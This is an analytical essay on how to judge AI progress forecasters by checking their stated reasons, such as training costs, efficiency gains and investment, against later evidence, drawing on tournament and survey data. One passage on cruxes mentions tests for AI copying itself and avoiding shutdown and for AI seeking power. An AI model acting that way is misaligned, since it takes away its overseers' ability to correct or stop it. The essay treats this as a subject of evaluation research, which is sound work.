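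Correct advance forecasts are much weaker evidence against luck when progress is fast. Someone guessing coin tosses gets ten in a row right less than once in a thousand attempts, but the invented group would win ten benchmark questions in a row 35% of the time by forecasting high. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction had no special merit in itself. He argued that people trust a hypothesis made before the facts were known because its author usually had some other ground for it, and that if it was only a guess, coming first adds nothing. That is a good reason to read forecasters' rationales as well as check when they made their forecasts.

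The British philosopher John Worrall has a stricter account of which facts can support a theory. Scientists often need data to fill in a number that a theory leaves open. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. According to Worrall, the pattern is then no evidence that light is a wave, because the physicists would have filled in a different wavelength if the bands had been further apart. But if they use that wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the result supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

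AI forecasters also choose numbers to fit past results. Suppose a group notices that scores on a test have risen by 6 points each time spending on training doubled, and puts that figure in its model. The past scores don't support the claim that spending drives scores, since the group would have used 3 or 9 if scores had risen by that much. Next year's scores could support it. Steinhardt's breakdown of GPT-4's 18-point gain on MATH has the same weakness, because he estimated the size of each cause after he knew the total, and the estimates had to add up to it. The list of likely causes he had published a year earlier turned out partly wrong, but it is better evidence about his reasoning because it could be tested against what happened.

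Worrall thinks a fact can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. For centuries before Copernicus put the sun at the centre, astronomers knew that the planets sometimes seem to move backwards. The backward motion still supports his theory, because it follows from watching the planets from a moving Earth. Worrall contrasts such natural assumptions with ones tailored to the fact, like the small extra circles that the older astronomy needed for each planet. Similarly, if a group sets the figures in its forecasting model using only data on language models, and the model also fits the earlier history of image recognition, that fit is evidence for the model even though the history was already public.

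According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo thinks a complete ban on using the same data twice would be too strict. The average of a class's exam scores is calculated entirely from the scores, yet the scores are excellent evidence for it, because they could not have added up to the same total if the average were different. Likewise, a group that uses a complete list of training runs to calculate how fast costs have grown can cite that list as evidence for the growth rate, but not as evidence that higher costs will raise models' test scores.

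### When a forecast fails and the forecaster blames something else

The main objection to testing a model by its implications is that a failed implication doesn't have to count against the model. Predictions also depend on side assumptions, and the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed experiment shows only that the main idea or at least one of those assumptions is false, not which. In the invented example, suppose the group gets one of the slow-progress questions right and four wrong, because robots sold much faster than it forecast. It might say that its model was sound and that an unforeseen government subsidy had made robots cheap. If a reader accepts this excuse and drops those four questions, only the one success remains, and the probability of M rises from 15% to 90%.

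Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. The philosopher Jon Dorling offered a Bayesian answer in 1979. In his example, astronomers had used Newton's theory to calculate how the moon's motion should speed up over time, assuming that tidal friction was too weak to matter, and the observations disagreed. Dorling imagined a scientist who was 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the assumption. The scientist also thought the observations 50 times more probable if tidal friction did matter than if it didn't and Newton was wrong. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of Newton's theory only from 90% to 89.7%, but lowers that of the assumption from 60% to 0.3%.

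Mayo replies that the same calculation can be done in reverse. If the scientist had initially been 90% sure of the assumption and 60% sure of the theory, and the other numbers had been swapped too, confidence in Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.3%. The calculation therefore describes how someone with those opinions would assign the blame, but doesn't show that the blame is deserved. *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses (2001)* makes a related criticism, that Dorling's kind of answer begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, though it proposes a different Bayesian answer. Similarly, readers who already trusted the group of forecasters will blame the subsidy, while readers who suspected it of optimism will blame the model.

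Experts seem reluctant to blame their own models. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, summarises Tetlock's study of almost 20 years of experts' political and economic forecasts. After surprises, experts who relied on one big idea changed their opinions by about 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, while those who drew on many ideas changed theirs by about 59%.

The best reply to Duhem is that an excuse is itself a claim, so the forecaster must state it and someone must test it on other questions. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutation central to science, objected to rescuing a theory with an assumption that nobody could test independently. Mayo's example of a better rescue is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight in order to test Einstein's theory. One set of photographs disagreed with Einstein. Arthur Eddington and others argued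 that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror, and they supported this with a detailed analysis of the photographs. Eddington's well-known faith in Einstein did not count as evidence, and if anything made his opponents more suspicious. (Robert Hudson has argued that there were good reasons to doubt the story about the mirror. Mayo's answer is that the photographs were suspect anyway, so the astronomers were right to discard them.)

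The excuse about robots can be tested in the same way. If a subsidy explains the sales, they should have stayed low in countries without one. If the subsidy also covered the kind of robot in the one question that the group got right, it should have raised those sales too. Four separate excuses for four failures would be much less believable than one that covered them all, since each would need its own evidence.

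Sometimes nobody can check whether an assumption held. Mayo would then blame neither the theory nor the assumption for a failure, because either might be responsible. This suggests leaving the question off a score sheet. But the same rule has to apply to successes, so a group that drops its failures because of an unverifiable subsidy should also drop any success that depended on there being no subsidy.

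## Checking stated reasons against evidence that arrives along the way

A forecaster who blames a failure on a surprise subsidy should show some evidence about the subsidy, and one who succeeds should be able to show evidence for the reasons behind the success. Much of that evidence arrives before the outcome is known. For example, someone who wrote in 2022 that AI would do well on a mathematics test by 2025 because companies would spend far more on training was also predicting higher spending in 2023 and 2024. If spending had stayed flat and AI had done well on the test anyway, the forecast would have been right but the stated reason would have been wrong.

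### Grading a rationale claim by claim

The check works best in a fixed order:

1. Copy out every factual claim in the rationale. "Training costs have been flat for years" is a factual claim, and "people are too excited about AI" isn't.
2. Mark whether the forecast depends on the claim, by asking how far the number would move if the claim were false.
3. Write down what the claim implies about a driver, with a figure and a date.
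4. Find evidence about the driver, and note when that evidence became public.
5. Grade the claim as true, false or unsettled. Then grade separately whether the driver moved the way the forecaster inferred from it.
6. Only now look at how the forecast turned out.

Step 5 has two grades because a forecaster can be right about a fact and wrong about what follows from it. The date in step 4 separates people who ignored evidence from people who couldn't have had it. The outcome comes last because graders who know it tend to find good reasoning behind good results, though few graders can avoid knowing how AI did on mathematics tests.

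The 2022 tournament produced unusually good material for this because each team had to summarise its members' arguments in writing. Each summary combines the whole team's arguments, though, so a grader can judge an argument but often can't tell whose forecast relied on it.

### What the largest training run would cost

Two of the tournament's questions concerned drivers of AI progress. One asked how much would be spent on computing for the largest single AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other asked how many times more efficient training an image classifier would have become since AlexNet, a landmark program of 2012. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (XPT is short for the tournament's name) compares the answers with the assumptions in a forecasting model built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and money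 behind AI.

| Driver | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91% |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

The tournament's growth figures run from each group's low forecast to its high one and cover 2024 to 2050, so they aren't strictly comparable with Epoch AI's ranges. The expert group has 14 to 19 people from every field in the tournament, only five to seven of whom specialised in AI.

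One team wrote that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, citing the similar costs of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and Google's language model PaLM. The low forecasts depended on this claim, because the people who made them mostly multiplied current costs by a modest amount. The claim was false. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 45 leading models and found that it had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the forecasts closed. If so, OpenAI had already spent more than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024. Outsiders could not have known that, because OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.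 The growth among earlier models was easier to see, though Epoch AI published its analysis of it only in 2023.

Another team calculated that if an earlier trend continued, a single training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. It correctly concluded that the trend could not last. The trend probably came from a 2018 OpenAI blog post, which estimated that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites later work that puts the doubling time nearer six months. But ruling out tenfold annual growth is no reason to expect growth of 10% a year, which is roughly where the forecasts ended up.

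A third argument concerned Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. DeepMind's researchers had found that earlier models were too big for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that there would not be enough text to train models above about 100 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), that GPT-4 would therefore "not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", and that companies would use less computing in the near term. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so nobody can check the claim about parameters directly. The claim about computing was wrong. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The usual estimate of the computing used, six times the parameters times the tokens, is about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than thirty times as many.

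It is harder to settle whether text was really running out, but even if it was, the shortage didn't have the effect the team expected. The team inferred that scarce text would hold computing down, but according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One forecaster had doubts at the time and remarked that collections of other data, such as video, could still grow.

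Several other claims were true but still misled the forecasters who made them. A team wrote that the days of easy money might be over and that Meta and Google were cutting costs, which they were in late 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published an influential model of AI timelines in 2020, also cited the downturn in August 2022 when she lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025. But the cuts did not extend to AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By mid-2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations.

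Teams also argued that cheaper chips would offset the growing size of models. Chips did get cheaper, but the teams greatly overestimated the effect. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If computing grows fivefold a year and its price per operation falls by a factor of 1.49, the cost still grows about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49). That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 times a year for training costs.

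One argument was that the cost of an experiment is capped because nobody sensible runs one for more than a few months. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. So there is a limit on time, but it did not limit cost, because companies added more chips. Another team thought AI systems might become modular, so that total spending rose while each experiment stayed small. That was half right. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took only about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, but final runs still got much more expensive.

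The arguments for higher spending held up better. One team pointed to strong competition between wealthy companies. Another expected developers to spend more on AI as it brought in more revenue. Both were good reasons, but the second team's median forecast for 2024 was only $25 million, so a team could state a good reason without using it in its forecast.

The most expensive training run of 2024 was probably the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges (the square root of the low figure times the high one) gives about $390 million, which is 11 times the superforecasters' median forecast and 6.5 times the experts'. This may be too high, since Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those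 based on wear on hardware that developers own. Half of $390 million is still more than three times the experts' median.

Some forecasts for 2030 have failed as well. In the discussion below *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar's personal assessment of the tournament's numbers, a critic gave the median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 as $100 million and the high-end forecast as $250 million. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded both in 2024. Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at $490 million. Cotra's model predicted a $1 billion run in 2025, about twice the cost of Grok 4, so forecasts could also be too high. Hadshar's own guess of $650 million, halfway between Cotra's cautious estimate and her main one, came closest.

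The current growth rate of costs is less certain. Dror Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive known run in Epoch AI's database and finds a tenfold rise between GPT-4's release in 2023 and July 2026, roughly a doubling each year and well short of 3.5 times. Companies publish less about their newest models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive runs. But even a doubling each year is above the top of Epoch AI's original range of 34% to 91%, and no tournament group's range came near it.

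### How fast training would become more efficient

By May 2019, training a classifier to AlexNet's level of performance took 44 times less computing than it had in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. One team extended that rate and projected a 382-fold gain over 2012 by the end of 2024 (44 × 8.7) and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030 (44 × 222). Most of the forecasts at or below the median assumed that progress would slow.

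Some of the reasons for expecting a slowdown were about the record of progress rather than the technology. One team noted that nobody had submitted a new entry to OpenAI's public table of efficiency results, and another that the table rarely changed and showed long periods without improvement. Both observations may well have been accurate, but a table that nobody updates will show no progress however much there is, so they should hardly have changed the forecast for efficiency itself. They are more relevant to a forecast of what the question's judges would find in the table, which some forecasters may have been making. Another team argued that a 44-fold gain is hard to sustain and that such rates usually fall back to the average. That is reasonable as a general rule, but the team named no cause for a slowdown that a grader could check.

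The base rate was the more serious problem. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that efficiency in computer vision had been improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. That is about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. On this estimate, even the forecasters who extended the old trend started from a rate that was too slow. The estimate came too late for them to use, and since it covers earlier years, it can't show whether progress slowed in 2023 and 2024. The claim that "the trend is a doubling every 16 months" is therefore probably false, and the claim that "the trend will slow" is unsettled. Hadshar gives Epoch AI's assumed range as 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year in one place and 0.35 to 0.75 in another, which suggests that this driver is hard to measure precisely.

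On a related question about the price of computing, some teams relied on out-of-date prices and so unknowingly forecast that computing would cost more in 2024 than it already did in 2022. Anyone could have caught the error at the time by looking up the current price.

### Whether the experts understood the drivers

The AI experts gave the actual benchmark results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If this was because they understood what was raising scores, they should also have forecast those causes better. The tournament's experts were more accurate on the cost of the largest run, and their ranges for spending growth and efficiency extended higher.

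This is weak evidence that they understood. Someone who expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $60 million had not foreseen the growth in spending that contributed to better models, and being wrong by a factor of 6.5 is only a little better than being wrong by a factor of 11. Every typical forecast in the tournament was also too low. A driver question can distinguish insight from a habit of forecasting high only if some of the people answering it guess too high. Cotra did, but wasn't among the tournament's forecasters. The figures also come from different groups. The benchmark figures are from AI specialists, but so few of them answered the driver questions that those figures are from all the experts together.

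The experts' forecasts also moved the wrong way. Their early forecasts for computing spending were far above the superforecasters' but still too low, and they fell after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly. Part of the fall might reflect who was answering at each stage, since people could join and leave the question. But if the fall is real, the experts gave up some of their lead in accuracy in response to arguments like the one that costs were stuck near $10 million. People who are confident of a mechanism don't behave that way. On the long-run threats, by contrast, Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

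Discussion didn't always bring forecasts closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that over the tournament, the spread of estimates for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI specialists, of whom there were only nine.

Another check is whether people's conclusions follow from their own forecasts of drivers such as spending and efficiency. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI. Hadshar put the tournament's driver forecasts into it and got a 53% chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' numbers and 65% with the experts'. When the organisers asked the forecasters directly about AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, they gave 3.75% and 16%. Hadshar thinks it very likely that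 the forecasters would reject the model's other assumptions, and the model defines transformative AI differently from the survey. Still, the gap is so wide that their views on spending and efficiency can't have done much to determine their views on when AI would transform the economy. By the second step of the procedure, a reader can therefore learn little about the long-run forecast from grading the driver forecasts.

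### A forecast published with its drivers

Most forecasters leave readers to infer what they expect to drive AI progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated his expectations in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the following year, did so too, and critics have since attacked its timelines model. Aschenbrenner argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was strikingly plausible by 2027. He expected the computing used in training to grow roughly threefold a year and better algorithms to add another threefold, so that "effective" computing would grow about tenfold a year. He also expected a huge rise in investment, AI revenue of around $100 billion a year, and a widening gap between the leading American companies and freely downloadable models.

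Nathan Delisle checked the essay's arithmetic for each driver in June 2025, and Jamie Harris reviewed its claims more broadly in March 2026. These grades are based on their findings and Epoch AI's data.

| Driver in the essay | Evidence by 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 3 times a year | 5 times a year on Epoch AI's trend | Held, and guessed low |
| Algorithms add another 3 times a year | Delisle found the combined pace roughly supported | Held, on loose evidence |
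| Investment soars | Investment ran ahead of his projections | Held, and guessed low |
| AI revenue near $100 billion a year | About $60 billion on Harris's most generous count | Behind schedule |
| Open models fall behind | Three to six months behind the leaders | Failed |

The first grade depends on how computing is measured. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times GPT-4's figure, and the runs were about three years apart, so the growth was about 2.9 times a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's number. He did not overestimate computing on either measure, which counts against the suspicion that he overestimated everything. It is weaker evidence of insight, because he was mostly extending a trend that was well known by 2024.

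Some of his errors may have cancelled out. He assumed that computing and algorithms would each improve by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If computing grew by 0.7 and algorithms improved by only 0.3, total progress would still match his forecast, though both parts were wrong. Nobody can rule this out, since Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is 0.21 to 0.65. Delisle found individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the line, which is about six months early or late if progress is tenfold a year.

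Aschenbrenner's forecast about investment is a clearer case. He expected growing revenue to attract it. Revenue grew more slowly than he expected, but investment came in faster than he had projected, because companies and their backers were willing to pay long before the income arrived. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic listed by Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. So investment, the driver that mattered for progress, held up, though partly for a reason Aschenbrenner had not given.

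The claim that open models would fall behind was wrong, at least on the natural reading. A narrower reading, that the very best models remain private, is true. A grader should choose the reading before looking at the evidence, and the broad one fits the essay better because its policy advice depended on it. Locking up the leading models delays rivals only a little if they can download a nearly equal one a few months later. But the forecast about 2027 didn't depend on open models falling behind, so Aschenbrenner could be right about the date of general intelligence and wrong about who would have it. The forecast of the date is still unresolved, since 2027 hasn't begun.

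### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Grading old rationales leaves room for argument about what people meant and which claims mattered to them. People who disagree can avoid some of that by naming beforehand their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. The typical sceptic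 spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

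To measure a crux, the organisers asked each participant how likely the event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't. The two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average to the person's current forecast. In the institute's illustration, a worried participant at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a development that would cut the risk to 6.2%, and that without it the risk is 29.7% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). A sceptic at 1% might name an event, also 20% likely, that would raise the risk to 3.37%, and put the risk at 0.41% otherwise. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least this informative, which the institute rates as 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

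The best shared crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. The answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

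That is a small result for eight weeks, but a much larger one may not have been possible. The institute points out that if a single question could settle a wide disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes concerned research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and AI seeking power.

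Progress on many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak cruxes for both sides. The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the worried). But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. So, by the participants' own account, a run of correct benchmark forecasts wouldn't do much to show which group was right about catastrophe.

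People who name their cruxes can't easily call an event irrelevant after promising that it would change their minds. But the promise is only a forecast. Tetlock's earlier experts changed their minds much less than their own probabilities required, and nobody will know until about 2030 whether these 22 do better. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would have changed their minds by then. The institute thinks people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising news, but some may just follow their friends.

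The institute has also looked for better questions using what it calls conditional trees, which are branching sets of questions about what would follow if an earlier event did or didn't happen. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about the developments that would change their minds about AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 given each possible answer. On average, the questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as AI questions from two public forecasting sites. That suggests the popular questions, on which most forecasters build their reputations, are poor tests of what people disagree about. But "informative" here measures how much the eight superforecasters expected to revise their forecasts, and worried experts might have ranked the questions differently.

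### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the institute has run a survey that collects forecasts together with the reasons for them, and repeats some questions to track changes of mind. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with a sample of the public. In the early results, intermediate evidence arrived within months.

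In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still years too slow, but five correct answers are little evidence for judging anyone's understanding.

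The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the same pattern in the spring 2026 survey. One question concerned METR's time horizon, here the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

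The superforecasters had been the group expecting slower progress, but they now expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected 2030. They had also revised their views more. Both groups rated, on a ten-point scale, how much AI would change society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20 to 8.06. If the superforecasters were simply cautious by temperament, one wouldn't expect them to forecast faster progress in AI's abilities than the experts did. They may have learned from their earlier misses what drives progress, or they may only have learned to add something to their first guess. Their rationales could help distinguish these explanations, since someone who understood more should be able to name a driver that had changed.

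The rationales show that people who give the same number can mean different things by it. Experts and superforecasters mostly forecast similar levels of progress, and the median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some panelists attributed the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Only the second explanation requires revenue per employee to rise, so that is the figure to check. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at about $14 million a year at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other technology company on Forbes magazine's list of the world's 2,000 largest companies. This slightly favours the second explanation. But both companies sell AI, and if other firms are buying it out of over-enthusiasm, a bubble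 would produce the same figures until it burst.

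## Whether the same reasons also predicted the questions a group got wrong

Someone who correctly expected companies to spend more on computing might have forecast high test scores however much the companies spent. The questions the same person or group got wrong can help show whether the stated reason mattered. If that reason produced the forecasts, it should have had some bearing on those questions too, or at least should not have led directly to the mistakes.

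### A table of reasons and questions

To run this test, a reviewer lists the mechanisms stated in a group's rationales and all the resolved questions in the set, including those the group got wrong. For each pairing of a mechanism with a question, the reviewer records whether the mechanism implies faster progress than a rival group expected, slower progress, or neither. The reviewer then counts how often each mechanism was right and compares that with the results of a rule that uses no mechanism and always forecasts faster progress than the rival group. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the outcomes records the implications.

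The table below does this for six questions from the 2022 tournament, the four on AI tests and two on climate technology, with the superforecasters as the rival group. The reasons are invented examples. "Faster" means higher test scores, cheaper hydrogen or more carbon captured. A direction is "right" if moving that way from the superforecasters' forecast would have brought a forecaster closer to the outcome.

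| Reason | Four AI tests | Cost of hydrogen | Carbon captured from air | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will spend far more on training AI | Faster: right | Silent | Silent | 4 of 4 |
| New technology beats cautious expectations | Faster: right | Faster: wrong | Faster: wrong | 4 of 6 |
| Software improves quickly, heavy plant slowly | Faster: right | Slower: right | Slower: right | 6 of 6 |
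| Bare rule: always faster than the rival | Faster: right | Faster: wrong | Faster: wrong | 4 of 6 |

The belief that new technology beats cautious expectations gives the same results as the bare rule, so a forecaster's record on these questions could not show that the belief was more than a lean. The reason about spending is right on all four of its questions, but so is the bare rule. Only the reason about software and heavy plant gives different answers from the bare rule. It does so twice and is right both times, but it would count for a forecaster only if it appeared in a rationale from 2022.

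A reason that applies only to AI can reasonably make no prediction about the price of hydrogen, which leaves that cell of the table blank. But a group that forecast the price of hydrogen had some reason for its number, and that reason belongs in the table too. If it was that costs keep falling as an industry grows, a reviewer should ask whether the group's AI forecasts rested on the same general faith in trends.

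### Hydrogen and captured carbon

Forecasters in the tournament predicted what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year. Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic, the experts more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert forecast $3.50 per kilogram for hydrogen and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon capture, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, which were 60 and 32 times the actual 0.01 million.

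The hydrogen result depends somewhat on whose costs one counts. Columbia Business School gives a range of about $4 to $12 per kilogram, which is wide because the technology is young and renewable power costs much more in some countries than in others. The superforecasters would have been roughly right if judged against the cheapest producers, but the experts' figure is below the whole range.

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate technology, and the experts forecast faster progress on both. This would happen if experts tended to forecast high, but it is not strong evidence that they did, because the AI and climate specialists were different people and no one person need have forecast high on both subjects. The two climate questions are also not fully independent, since both depend on cheap renewable power and on governments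 and investors being willing to pay for green technology.

The climate results are some evidence about specialists in general. People may choose a field because they expect it to matter, and they read its plans and targets, which tend to be hopeful. If that makes specialists in every field forecast fast progress, it probably affected the AI specialists too. As a rough calculation, suppose that specialists either lean high in every field or are equally likely to lean high or low in each one. The climate specialists were certain to lean high in the first case and had a 50% chance of doing so in the second, so their lean doubles the odds of a general one. Someone who began at even odds should end at 2 to 1. A general lean wouldn't rule out insight into the subject.

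Comparing the same people's forecasts on both subjects would be more informative. Some AI specialists presumably answered the questions about hydrogen and carbon capture, since the organisers assigned the short-range questions at random. If those who gave the highest forecasts for MATH also expected the cheapest hydrogen, that would look like a general tendency to expect fast progress. Their greater accuracy on AI would be harder to dismiss if their hydrogen forecasts fell on both sides of the superforecasters'. With so few specialists, neither result would be conclusive.

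The superforecasters' record is also mixed. They were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimists in general. A habit of expecting somewhat less change than specialists do would explain their position on all six questions. This habit hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on climate technology.

More climate questions resolve in 2030, covering hydrogen, carbon capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Other questions will be less useful for this purpose, such as the number of international public-health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. Both groups expected about two, so the answer can't favour either group.

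### A survey in which the misses went both ways

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey on AI progress in 2025 in which respondents could give reasons for their forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Most who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less.

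Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the supplied code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

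| Question | Starting figure given | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

There was no rival group, so the natural simple rule is to forecast above the median on every question. That rule would have been right on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and wrong on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The median was almost exactly right on the other two questions.

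The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result, but this was partly an accident. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, and reported a score of about 24%. The previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The overall median was close to the result because it combined forecasts from both periods.

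### What the reasons implied for other questions

Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some wrote that the tasks were hard, without turning that into a number. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions looks dangerous and invites scrutiny. If that reason were sound, it would also have kept down the risk ratings that OpenAI published for its own models, which the survey also covered. But the ratings rose in cybersecurity and model autonomy. Epoch AI counts the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as having risen too, although OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and the organisers at first thought that nobody would be able to settle that question. The median respondent put the chance of the first two increases at 60% and 65%, and of the last at only 30%. Epoch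 AI notes that a company's wish to hide danger would apply to every category, so it can't explain why people went wrong mainly on one. The bigger mistake was to doubt that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training.

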